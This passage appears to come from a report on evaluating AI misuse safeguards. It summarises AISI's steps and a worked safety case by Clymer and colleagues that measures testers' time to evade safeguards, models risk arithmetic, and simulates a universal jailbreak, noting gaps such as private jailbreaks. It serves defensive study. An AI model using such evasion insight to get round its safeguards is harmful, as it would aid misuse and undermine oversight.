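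3. Document evidence that they work, such as attacks by human testers, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. Outside organisations should gather some of this evidence or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write a justification that others can review.

A leave-one-family-out test belongs in step 3 because it uses existing data. Step 4 is necessary because no such test can cover every future attack.

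AISI had not listed a revised version of the principles among its safeguards research by 23 November 2026. The closest successor is a broader statement, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October. AISI writes that rapid progress has outpaced several practices developers use to manage risk. It wants to help the industry agree on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and does not seek to impose requirements on developers. An international network of similar institutes also completed its first best-practice document in 2026, as AISI (2026) reported from the network's meeting in Seoul.

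#### From effort to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed worked example that AISI has helped to write. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Human testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many requests each tester gets answered relative to the time spent evading the safeguards.

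The developer adds the time needed to evade the safeguards to the time the harmful project would take without them. Suppose a project needs 100 answers and a novice can use five a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards for all 100 requests takes another 40 days, the project takes 60 days. Suppose also that ten people a year attempt the project, half of them would persist for 20 days but only one in twenty for 60, and anyone who persists long enough has a 10% chance of success. The safeguards would then reduce the expected number of successes from 0.5 a year to 0.05. The developer multiplies 0.05 by the damage from each success and subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI assistant.

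This method connects test results to harm, which a detection rate alone can't do. But it depends on estimates of how many people would try and how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues describe their version as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

They also say the testers should be more capable than the novices in the scenario, have at least the same resources, and earn large rewards for success. The developer shouldn't train the safeguards on the testers' attacks, except through the routine fixes that would also happen after release. Otherwise the safeguards could become good at stopping these testers in particular, much as a monitor can overfit to an attack family that its builders have tested on repeatedly.

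#### Planning for a sudden failure

Clymer and colleagues recommend that testing continue for as long as the system is in use, because pre-release results are difficult to extrapolate to later attacks. Testers would also search the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks, as real users might. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed an agreed limit, the developer would have one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

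They test whether a month is fast enough by simulating the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to pass the limit, because novices need time to complete a harmful project. This result doesn't depend on past families being exchangeable, because they assume that the next attack defeats every safeguard.

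The argument depends on somebody noticing the attack. If the jailbreak stays private, the month for responding may not start until much of the harm is under way. The argument also fails for harms that an attacker can cause within days or with only a few answers. Clymer and colleagues expect that developers probably couldn't respond fast enough in such cases, and they leave the problem open.
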